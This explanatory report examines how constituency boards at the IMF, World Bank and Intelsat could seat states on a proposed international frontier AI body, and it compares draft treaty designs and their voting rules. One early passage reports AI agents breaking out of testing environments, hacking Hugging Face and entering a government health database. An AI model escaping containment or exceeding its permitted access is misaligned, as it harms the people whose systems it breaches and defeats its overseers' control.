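# Constituency boards for an international frontier AI body: how groups of states share a seat, a vote and a director

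## What a constituency board is and why an AI body might use one

A constituency board is a governing board on which groups of countries, called constituencies, share seats. Each constituency elects one director, who speaks for all its members and casts their votes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, and its sister institution, the World Bank, have had boards like this since the 1940s. Governments and scientists are now calling for an international body to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly every state could claim an interest in such a body, so its designers would have to decide who sits on the board. Constituencies are one of the few methods for doing this that have a long track record.

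### Too many states for one table

An organisation's plenary is the meeting where every member has a seat, such as the UN General Assembly or the IMF's Board of Governors. Plenaries are poorly suited to quick decisions. The UN has 193 member states, and if a delegate from each speaks for five minutes, one round of speeches takes about sixteen hours. The same round with 25 people takes about two hours.

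Plenaries also meet rarely. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, first met in July 2026 and will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Dialogue exists for discussion and the General Assembly can convene an emergency session within a day. But ten months is a long gap when the subject is AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, that same July, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. An overseer that met once a year would take up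 such events long after the companies involved had either dealt with them or failed to do so.

The usual remedy is a small board that meets often and acts for everyone, but this leaves most states without a seat. If each of 25 seats belongs to a single state, 168 UN members have none.

In AI, that would add to an existing grievance. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a finding by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group, that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never before joined an AI debate, and that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often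 have no say in rules that affect them. A constituency board is meant to stay small while still giving every state a director who represents it.

### The IMF's board in outline

The IMF has 25 directors, whom member countries elect singly or in groups. The Managing Director, who heads the staff, chairs the board. The board runs the Fund's day-to-day business, usually meets several times a week, and works largely from papers that management and staff write. Directors therefore mostly react to proposals that others have drafted, and an AI board would probably do the same with its evaluators' reports.

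The board has 25 seats for about 190 members, an average of seven or eight countries per seat. A few of the largest members have a director to themselves, so the groups that share a director are larger than that on average.

At the IMF, a director casts the combined votes of the countries in their group. Votes are weighted, so some members have more than others. Most of a member's votes come from its quota, the Fund's measure of its size, and a smaller number, called basic votes, go equally to every member. In an invented constituency of three countries with 50, 30 and 20 votes, the director would have 100. The country with 20 votes never casts them itself, and if it disagrees with the other two, the director can cast its votes differently only if the rules allow the total to be split.

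Weighted voting is attractive for an AI body because so few countries build frontier models. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against, as did Paraguay. Equal votes do not reflect that the United States has more to regulate than the 117 states that approved the panel combined. But weighting alone would not have won US support, because the American delegate objected to giving international bodies any authority over AI.

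### Three ways to fill a small board

Boards with a geographical pattern to their seats differ in whose votes each director casts, though people often describe all of them as representing "constituencies". There are three arrangements, and an organisation can mix them.

**A state can hold a seat alone.** The five permanent members of the UN Security Council do, as do the IMF members that elect a director alone. The holder of the seat takes instructions from one government and casts that government's votes, and other states have no say in how the seat is used.

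**A state can hold a seat reserved for its region and still vote for itself.** The General Assembly elects the Security Council's other ten members this way, for two-year terms, with a set number of seats for each region. When Kenya held an African seat in 2021 and 2022, it cast its own vote. Other African governments could lobby Kenya, and African members of the Council do try to coordinate, but the UN Charter gave those governments no power to instruct it and no share of its vote. A regional seat guarantees that someone from the region is present, but a particular small state has to wait its turn.

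States that take turns in a limited number of seats can wait a long time. Suppose an AI body had 193 members and 25 seats, with seven large states sitting permanently and the other 186 taking equal two-year turns in the remaining 18. Each of the 186 would serve about two years in every twenty-one. Actual elections are less even, since larger and better-connected states tend to run more often and win, so some countries would wait longer.

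**A director casts the votes of a named group of countries.** Only this arrangement is a constituency in the strict sense. The quickest test is to ask for the list of countries each director represents. If each member country appears on exactly one list, and each director votes on behalf of their whole list, the board is a constituency board. With the same 25 seats and the same seven large states, the other 186 countries would form 18 groups of about ten, and every country would have a director at every meeting. Each country in a group gives up its turn as an independent voter in exchange for a permanent share, about a tenth, of one director's attention. Whether this is a good trade depends a great deal on the director.

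The distinction matters when a small state dislikes how a vote was cast. It has no formal complaint against a regional member, which was casting its own vote, but it can object that a constituency director misused votes that partly belonged to the small state. What it can do beyond objecting varies between organisations.

### Where the AI debate stands

The proposal with the most political weight is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026 during the UN's annual gathering of leaders. It calls on companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution"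 that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Those three functions do not all need the same kind of body. A plenary could approve standards once a year after technical committees had drafted them. Verification is harder to run that way because disputes over what inspectors may see, or what they found, come up continuously. Convening states at a threshold is harder still because somebody has to decide within days that a model has crossed it, possibly over the developer's protests. The case for a small standing board therefore depends on how much verification and threshold convening governments want. If they settle for an institution that publishes standards and hosts meetings, a secretariat and a plenary would be enough, and constituencies would be unnecessary.

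Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the appeal at its launch. They include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and ministers from Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven of the 20 countries are European, not counting Türkiye and Kazakhstan, and none is in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. The more serious gap is among states with large AI industries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. The appeal is also not binding. It founds no agency and specifies no thresholds, and governments would have to negotiate both (Hindustan Times, 2026).

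Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. China argued for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The two governments have agreed on a narrower, bilateral deal about AI incidents.

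Support for some kind of institution grew over the autumn, mostly among countries that do not build the largest models:

- On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious incidents, as Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) relates.
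- On 28 October Stubb and Støre hosted an online meeting of leaders from 31 countries. Experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms next, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. By then more than 30 states had joined the September appeal, by the count in Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot scheme for sharing incident reports, as The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports. The United States and China had still not signed.
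- On 9 November France, which had stayed out of the September appeal, launched one of its own. The first governments to sign the text, which the Prime Minister of Canada released as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, alongside companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

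On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). A framework is looser than an institution, and Guterres spoke of compatible national approaches rather than a single model for all. The summit's closing statement was a political appeal with no firm funding, and the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, so he will not be there to press the matter.

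The most recent vote suggests how hard the negotiation would be. On 25 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all member states, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft affirms the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI in development, and that the United States and the European Union objected to it. Russia wrote the draft, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. EconoTimes, working from the UN's release, gives 47 abstentions, while CNews gives 42. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. Western governments will have noticed that they can lose on AI in a body with one vote per state, which probably makes them keener on weighted votes or a small board. Many of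 the 79 states that voted for the draft would see either as a way to take back what they had just won.

As of early December 2026, no international body has the functions that the September signatories described. The closest existing bodies have different functions. The UN's scientific panel assesses evidence but does not regulate. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, but one of the two AI powers assembled that membership without the other. The United Kingdom wants to broker a global agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

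So nobody has yet had to offer a small country a share of a seat on a frontier AI board. If the offer comes, the country's government will want to know how much voice a state gets through a seat it shares with perhaps ten others. It will also want to know what makes the director use that voice as the state wishes, when the director also has to answer to the rest of the group.

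## How proposed AI bodies would seat states

No published proposal for an AI body appears to have groups of countries share a director, though the literature is large and one may exist. Few proposals specify voting rules. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI institutions, leaves open even whether such a body should decide by consensus or by simple majority. A few drafts do set out seats and votes, from which one can work out what a small country would get and what the largest countries would give up under each.

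### Fifteen seats with one vote each

A 2025 draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Each member country would have one vote in a plenary, the Conference of the Parties, which would meet at least once a year to set policy and adopt the budget. A 15-member Executive Council would make the other decisions, including appointing the Director-General, who would run the technical staff, and approving challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site because another country suspects a violation.

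Five of the 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with geographical balance. These are regional seats like the one Kenya held on the Security Council, so each elected state votes only for itself. If all 193 UN members joined and the 188 without permanent seats took equal turns, each would serve one two-year term about every 38 years.

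The permanent five keep their seats in this design but lose their veto. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides, which is eight votes if all 15 vote. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes two thirds, or ten of 15 votes, so the ten elected members could in principle choose the head of the agency even if all five permanent members objected.

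The great powers could still boycott the council. It needs ten of its fifteen members present to do business, so at least six would have to stay away to stop a meeting. The five permanent members would therefore need one elected member to join them, and the United States and China could not block a meeting by themselves.

Small states would benefit from this design because they would have an equal vote on the budget and an occasional seat on the council. It is much harder to see why the United States would sign, since eight other governments could send inspectors into an American data centre over its objections. The United States and China would also have only two of the council's 15 votes between them, although contributions would follow a version of the UN scale, on which they together pay about 42% of the regular budget.

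The draft handles the need for speed sensibly. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change some limits, such as the cap on computing power for training a model. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it within that time. The most urgent decisions therefore would not have to wait for a board, however its seats were filled.

### A council of two

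*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the same aim and uses many of the same mechanisms, but it gives power to an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China. Both must agree before the council adopts anything new, and either can veto a decision by the technical staff. There is no plenary, so the other parties have no vote. Council members pay the whole regular budget.

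Under the draft, the council can invite other parties of its choice to deliberative sessions, where they can join the debate and see the sensitive information they need for it, but cannot vote. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines essential to advanced chips, would be an obvious candidate. But because decisions need consensus, each new member would gain a veto, which gives the first two members a reason to admit few others. Scher and colleagues also argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve changes.

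The rules would restrict even fairly small training runs in countries without a vote. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps a computer performs), slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The authors estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. A Brazilian university with that many chips would thus need permission from two foreign governments for any training run longer than about a week, and Brazil would have no vote on the threshold.

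The double veto also weakens the emergency power. The Director-General can tighten a limit for 30 days here too, but the change then lapses unless both governments approve it, so either could end a restriction it disliked by withholding approval. The paper says that its council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, presumably meaning the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board.

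### Votes in proportion to investment

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, instead describes an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It calls the organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite body that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The note is work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it is one of the few proposals for an AI body that give numbers for weighted votes.

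Countries would buy equity in the project and vote in proportion to their shares. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
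| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the vote, could make them alone.

Major decisions need two thirds of the vote. They include which company builds the AI, what constraints its behaviour must meet, when to deploy it and whether to amend the treaty. The nine founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If the eight allies had equal stakes of just under 1.9%, the founders would have about 65% without any one of them and would need votes from outside the group. The United States can block a major decision alone, since everyone else together has 48%.

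In the main proposal, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The allies should care more about this rule than about their equity, because it would let any four of them block a decision, even though with equal stakes they would have only 7.5% of the votes between them. The draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves the rule out. Without it, the United States could go ahead with a deployment over the objections of all eight allies if it won just under 15% of the votes from the other shareholders.

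The United States might even be able to take major decisions alone, because Forethought does not specify whether the required two thirds refers to all equity or only to equity that votes. Companies can buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, only 77% of the equity could vote, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of that. Presumably nobody intended this, but allies negotiating a real treaty would want to check which equity the two thirds refers to.

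Most states other than the founders would have no seat. The board would have a representative for each country with more than 1% of the investment. The 23% on sale could therefore support at most 22 more seats, and only if companies bought almost none of it and no country bought much more than it needed for a seat. With the nine founders, the board would have at most 31 seats, leaving out at least 162 of the UN's 193 members. New Zealand could have no seat despite being a founder. Its economy is little more than a hundredth of the eight allies' combined total, so if they divided their 15% by economic size, it would hold about 0.2%.

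The reserved 10% would do little to help countries reach the threshold for a seat. Half of it is divided equally among countries and half by population. With 193 countries in good standing, each equal share would be 0.026%, and Barbados's population would add almost nothing to that. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% in total, which is still below the threshold. It is doubtful that these shares would count towards a seat, because the note lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and a country can be in good standing without being a member. The proposal also does not include a plenary where holders of small shares could vote.

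### The original Intelsat let small investors share a seat

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 based votes on each member's expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote. Its share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%.

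The negotiators evidently chose the majorities with particular countries in mind. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For certain decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions, but could not block them if the United States and the other three countries agreed. In practice, Forethought reports, members took most decisions unanimously.

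Intelsat also had a rule for sharing seats, which the AI version lacks. Under the 1964 arrangements, a member needed a 1.5% stake for a place on the governing committee, and two or more members could combine their stakes to reach it. The permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, kept this principle for the new Board of Governors. Investors whose combined shares met the minimum could send one governor, who cast the votes of the whole group. Five or more small investors from the same region could send a governor even if their combined share fell below the minimum, but the treaty limited these regional governors to two per region and five in all. Both kinds of group were constituencies in the strict sense.

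Suppose that eleven Caribbean states each bought 0.1% of Intelsat for AGI. A single country that invested their combined 1.1% would earn a seat. The eleven states could have sent a governor under the old Intelsat rule, but they would have no one on the board under the AI proposal.

Small countries without a seat would lose very little voting power, since 1.1% of the vote rarely matters when one member has 52%. But they would miss the chance to read the board's papers, question the managers and hear about the project's plans to deploy a system before it did so. The project would also lose, because a small country that can never get a seat has less reason to invest or to keep its membership promise not to train its own frontier models without the project's approval.

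The United States would keep all its votes if the pooling rule were added. The main drawback is probably weaker security. Each extra director and their staff might leak information about the most valuable technology in the world, and preventing leaks is a high priority in the proposal. A board could limit that risk by showing the most sensitive papers only to some directors, but the others would then vote without full information.

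### Why great powers would insist on control

The usual defence of these lopsided designs is that the great powers will not join on other terms. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will sign only if it suits their security and economic interests. Forethought admits that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international governance.

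*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules, which member states could update by vote. If an update needs 67 votes out of 100, a state with fewer than 34 cannot block it alone. A great power in that position would fear that the others might combine to slow down the type of chip or model it mainly uses, or try to force it to share its technology. The paper concludes that major states would probably negotiate a veto in practice, whatever the formal voting system. If that is right, Washington would turn down an arrangement like the ISIA council, where the United States has one vote in 15 and no veto.

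Congress passed the law that led to Intelsat in August 1962. Within a month, according to Forethought, the US government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, because it wanted weighted votes and expected them to ask for one vote per nation. More recently, the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, even though the panel is purely advisory.

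These arguments make a good case for a veto but a weaker one for control. A state that fears hostile rules needs enough votes to block them, 34% in the example above, rather than the 52% that lets it impose ordinary decisions on everyone else. Forethought defends the larger figure as politically realistic and as a way to decide quickly. Both points are reasonable, but the first is a guess about what Washington would accept, and nobody has yet tested it in a negotiation.

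### Why other states might refuse

China is the hardest case for Forethought's proposal, which would invite it to join, but not as a founder. Even if China bought the entire 23% on sale, it could not pass anything by itself or block a major decision that the nine founders supported. To join, it would have to give up training frontier models independently. That is a lot to give up for a minority stake, since China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

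China also has its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The July signatories to its founding agreement included Russia, Brazil, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

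It is less clear how much say those members will have. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international AI institutions and instruments shortly before the signing. They found WAICO unusually open, since any sovereign state could join without a test of its values. But they gave it one point out of five for its formal machinery, tying it with two statements of principle for the lowest score. At that stage, its founders had not settled who would fund it or make its decisions. Neither Xinhua's nor Reuters's account of the signing mentions voting rules.

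Developing countries have asked for much more than easy entry. In 2023, during talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, the G77 bloc and China demanded "full and equal participation of all States", according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Xinhua quoted Guterres as telling the Shanghai conference in July that "Every nation needs a seat at the table". Neither the two-power council nor Intelsat for AGI would come close to full and equal participation.

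The best-known figure behind this complaint is the UN advisory body's count of 118 states that took part in none of seven AI governance initiatives. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, repeats the count and adds that only seven countries took part in all seven. The remaining 68 joined some but not all.

The seven countries that took part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7, and no other country could have done so because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The advisory body also counted only initiatives outside the UN. If it had included UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of that agency's members adopted, hardly any state would have counted as absent. The count therefore shows that most governments are missing from the smaller groups where the richer countries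 have done much of their work on AI. That is still a fair grievance, and a frontier AI board with 31 seats would repeat the pattern. The World Internet Conference recommends hearings before major decisions and a substantive role for developing countries in writing the rules, but it does not propose how to divide seats.

Other countries have accepted American dominance before. According to Forethought, when the United States proposed Intelsat, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system. They concluded that their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated the best terms they could and won a commitment to renegotiate them. Under the permanent treaty, the United States had at most 40% of the votes, and the American company that had managed the system lost that role.

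Today's allies may be in a stronger position, because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips. Forethought's proposal would also give the founding countries, but no others, two safeguards that do not depend on votes. Their leaders would all have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could put the parts together.

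Like Intelsat's first agreements, the proposed AI treaty is interim. Members would negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. This promise looks weaker than the one the Europeans got. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. Five years after AGI, the United States might need its partners much less than it does now. An ally that wanted a larger share would do better to insist on a fixed date likely to fall before AGI arrives.

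A state with no chip factories and no AI companies cannot bargain like this. It can refuse to join, but its refusal alone would have little effect. Its best hope is to combine with others in the same position, as Intelsat's smaller investors could, and ask for a shared seat. The great powers could grant that and still keep their vetoes.

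## How constituencies form and choose their director

Every two years, each IMF member country votes for one candidate for the board, and the countries that voted for the same winner form that director's constituency until the next election. Countries can change groups only at an election. The Articles of Agreement, the Fund's founding treaty, do not list the constituencies.

### An IMF election step by step

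The IMF adopts new rules for each election. A committee of directors drafts them, the full board endorses them, and the Board of Governors must then approve them with 85% of the total vote. This majority is needed because the IMF's Articles provide for only 20 directors, and any other number must be approved by that margin at every election. Five of today's 25 seats must therefore be reapproved every two years. An IMF lawyer confirmed at a June 2020 meeting that members' promise to keep a larger board was political and not legally binding, according to the minutes (IMF, *Committee on Rules for the 2020 Regular Election of Executive Directors*, 2023).

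The IMF's *Rules for the 2022 Regular Election of Executive Directors* (2022) gave governors a month to nominate candidates and six and a half weeks to vote, and required each governor to cast all of their country's votes for one person. Groups normally agree on a candidate beforehand, so there are as many candidates as seats and one ballot is enough. Directors take office on 1 November, serve for two years and can stand again.

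Any country may try to elect a director alone. Until 2016 the five members with the largest quotas each appointed a director without an election, according to the IMF's *Governance Structure*. Those five (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) still had seats to themselves after the change, as did China and Saudi Arabia. Russia once sat alone, but by 2020 it shared its seat with Syria. The Star's *Sanctioned former Russia central banker joins IMF* (2024) describes the seat's new director as representing both countries.

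Every other country has to combine its votes with others, within limits. In 2022 a group could have at most 8% of the total vote, which prevented very large blocs, and a candidate normally needed at least 2%, which pushed small members to band together. The Fund's secretary explained the upper limit in 2020 with three invented countries that have 6%, 3% and 2% of the vote and support the same candidate. Under the rules, the largest country counts first. The 6% country joins, and so does the 3% country, even though this brings the total to 9%, because a country's votes cannot be split. The 2% country then has to find another director, so small countries are the first to lose their place in an overfull group. Only the 8% limit can keep a country out, so a group cannot turn away a country it dislikes.

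The lower limit does not apply if there are exactly as many candidates as seats. In 2020 two directors had only 1.62% and 1.59% of the vote. If a 25th candidate had stood for the 24 seats, the lower limit would have applied, and the candidate with the fewest votes could have been eliminated. The smallest groups keep their seats partly because other governments choose not to put up extra candidates.

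The World Bank still has both appointed and elected directors. Its board has 25 directors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), but the World Bank's *Rules for the 2024 Regular Election of Executive Directors* (2024) covered only 19 of them, because the six largest shareholders appoint their own. Each elected director needed at least 2% of the votes in the election and could receive no more than 10%. The Bank's founding treaty provided for seven elected seats and set a much narrower range of 14% to 15%. An equal seventh is just over 14%, so the founders evidently wanted groups of nearly equal weight. Under the 2024 limits, one elected director could have five times as many votes as another. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice, since a narrow range makes the seats more equal but leaves countries less free to choose their partners.

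An IMF member that does not vote in a board election has no director for two years. To prevent this, the Fund's staff have waited outside governors' hotel rooms until a minute before the deadline, collected ballots over WhatsApp and, in 2010, telephoned the South Pacific in the middle of the night in Washington. Venezuela could not vote in 2020 because the Fund's members did not recognise a government there, so the Fund had no governor whose vote it could accept. A member without a director can informally ask a director to look after its interests, and it can send a representative when the board discusses a matter that particularly affects it, but nobody casts its votes. An AI body would need a way to handle such cases, since a country with a disputed government could still have large data centres.

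### Groups form by agreement

Some constituencies are regional. The Nordic and Baltic countries share a director, as do most of the states of Southeast Asia. Many others span several regions. In the 2020 list, Ghana was in a group with Iran, Pakistan and Morocco, Cabo Verde and Timor-Leste were in Brazil's group, and Ireland shared a director with Canada and ten small states in and around the Caribbean. The Swiss-led group now includes Poland, Serbia, Liechtenstein and six former Soviet republics, including Azerbaijan and Tajikistan, according to Report's *Christoph Baumann-Kesten to represent Azerbaijan in IMF's governing body* (2026).

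Groups like the Swiss one mix rich countries that finance the Fund with poorer ones that may need to borrow from it. The poorer members get a director who carries more votes, and sometimes other benefits. Italy gave technical assistance to some members of its group, and Canada was a major donor to many of its Caribbean partners (Woods and Lombardi 2006, *Uneven Patterns of Governance*). But the director's own government may want the opposite of what a borrower wants, for example on the charges that borrowers pay.

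Countries often change groups in search of a better post. Spain, Poland and Greece once belonged to Italy's group. Spain left in 1978 for a Central American group where it could take turns as director with Mexico and Venezuela. Poland went to the Swiss group, which gave it the post of alternate, the deputy who votes when the director is away. Greece left to become alternate in Iran's group, then came back when Spain's departure freed the post of alternate in Italy's group.

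Whole groups also merge and split. In the mid-2000s, Belgium and the Netherlands each led a constituency. In 2012 the Fund raised its upper limit from 5.5% to 8% and reduced its lower limit from 2.5% to 2% so that advanced European countries could combine their seats. By 2020 Belgium was in the Dutch group, while Austria, Hungary, Turkey and several of Belgium's other former partners had a group of their own.

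A small country's bargaining power depends on whether the country leading its constituency needs its votes. Canada had 2.9% of all IMF votes in Woods and Lombardi's data, enough to meet a 2% minimum by itself, so its partners had little leverage from threatening to leave. Switzerland had only 1.6%, and when it joined the Fund in 1992 it used diplomacy and incentives to recruit former Eastern-bloc countries. A minimum vote share therefore gives small states more bargaining power, if it is too high for some middle-sized countries to reach alone.

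### Who holds the seat

Several governments in a group may want its one seat. In some groups the same country always takes it, as India does in its group with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka, and as Canada and Italy do in theirs.

In other groups, a few of the larger members take turns and the rest wait indefinitely. When Woods and Lombardi studied Argentina and Chile's six-country group, those two alternated, and Peru got two years in about every ten. Australia used to hold its group's seat permanently, but agreed to share it with South Korea in four-year turns from 2004. Switzerland seems to have made a similar concession, since Woods and Lombardi counted it as a permanent holder but its group's representative spoke of a rotation scheme in 2020.

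The African groups rotate the seat most widely, passing it among all their members. In the mid-2000s, a country in the 19-member group, then led by Nigeria, usually supplied the alternate for two years and then the director for two. In the 24-member group, led by Equatorial Guinea, each term lasted four years.

These customs can change without any change to the Fund's rules. Egypt had almost always held the seat of the group that covers much of the Arab world, but in November 2026 the seat passed to Ali Alhosani, the first director from the United Arab Emirates, according to EnterpriseAM's *Ali Alhosani to succeed Mohamed Maait on IMF Executive Board in November* (2026). The handover shows that Egypt held the seat only by custom, though a single handover does not establish a rotation.

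Some groups set out their arrangements in a constituency agreement, and others rely on convention. The Articles let each director appoint an alternate, but in practice the group often decides in advance which country will fill that post. The group may also divide the posts of senior adviser and adviser among its members. Advisers help the director and can attend most meetings but cannot vote. For a country that will never supply the director, an adviser's post may be the only way to have one of its own officials working at the institution.

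Many agreements cover both the IMF and the World Bank, which gives members more posts to trade. In April 2026 the Argentina–Chile group had different directors at the two institutions, and Argentina's economy minister held the group's seat on the ministerial committee that advises both (Development Committee, 2026). Such bargains are hard to reopen. In 2020 several directors wanted terms to begin in August instead of November, so that new directors would not have to move their children in the middle of a school term. Directors from rotating groups warned that the change would disrupt schedules their governments had negotiated years ahead, and the board postponed the decision.

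If a director leaves more than 90 days before the end of the term, the countries that elected the director choose a replacement by a majority of the weighted votes cast. India had 80% of its group's votes in the mid-2000s, so it could have filled a vacancy against the wishes of all three partners.

### Which groups serve their smaller members

Woods and Lombardi examined all 16 multi-country constituencies on what was then a 24-seat board for 184 members. For each group they calculated the largest member's share of the votes and a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all members have equal votes and approaches 1 when one member has nearly all of them. They then compared these figures with who held the seat. Half of the groups appear here:

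| Group led by | Members | Largest member's share of votes | Gini coefficient | Who held the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 12 | 79% | 0.90 | Canada |
| India | 4 | 80% | 0.80 | India |
| Netherlands | 12 | 49% | 0.69 | Netherlands |
| Nigeria | 19 | 29% (South Africa) | 0.63 | All members in turn |
| Spain | 8 | 33% | 0.62 | Spain, Mexico and Venezuela in turn |
| Belgium | 10 | 41% | 0.56 | Belgium |
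| Equatorial Guinea | 24 | 18% (DR Congo) | 0.41 | All members in turn |
| Iran | 7 | 28% | 0.41 | Iran |

Woods and Lombardi conclude that the way a group runs itself mostly reflects how evenly its votes are spread, but the fit is fairly loose. They name four exceptions. Australia had begun to share its seat despite its dominance, while Belgium, Egypt and Iran kept theirs even though votes in their groups were fairly equal. Nigeria's group could count as a fifth, since it shared its seat much more widely than Spain's group despite having slightly less equal votes. A government choosing a group should probably pay more attention to the agreement it is offered than to how the group's votes are spread.

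In some groups, a rich country speaks for borrowers. Several board members told Woods and Lombardi that, in these groups, the directors from Belgium and Spain tended to advance their borrowers' views, while those from the Netherlands and Switzerland sided more often with creditors. Woods and Lombardi attribute this partly to financial interests and partly to whether other members of the group could act as a check on the director. Mexico and Venezuela, for example, each had nearly as many votes as Spain and could hold a Spanish director to account.

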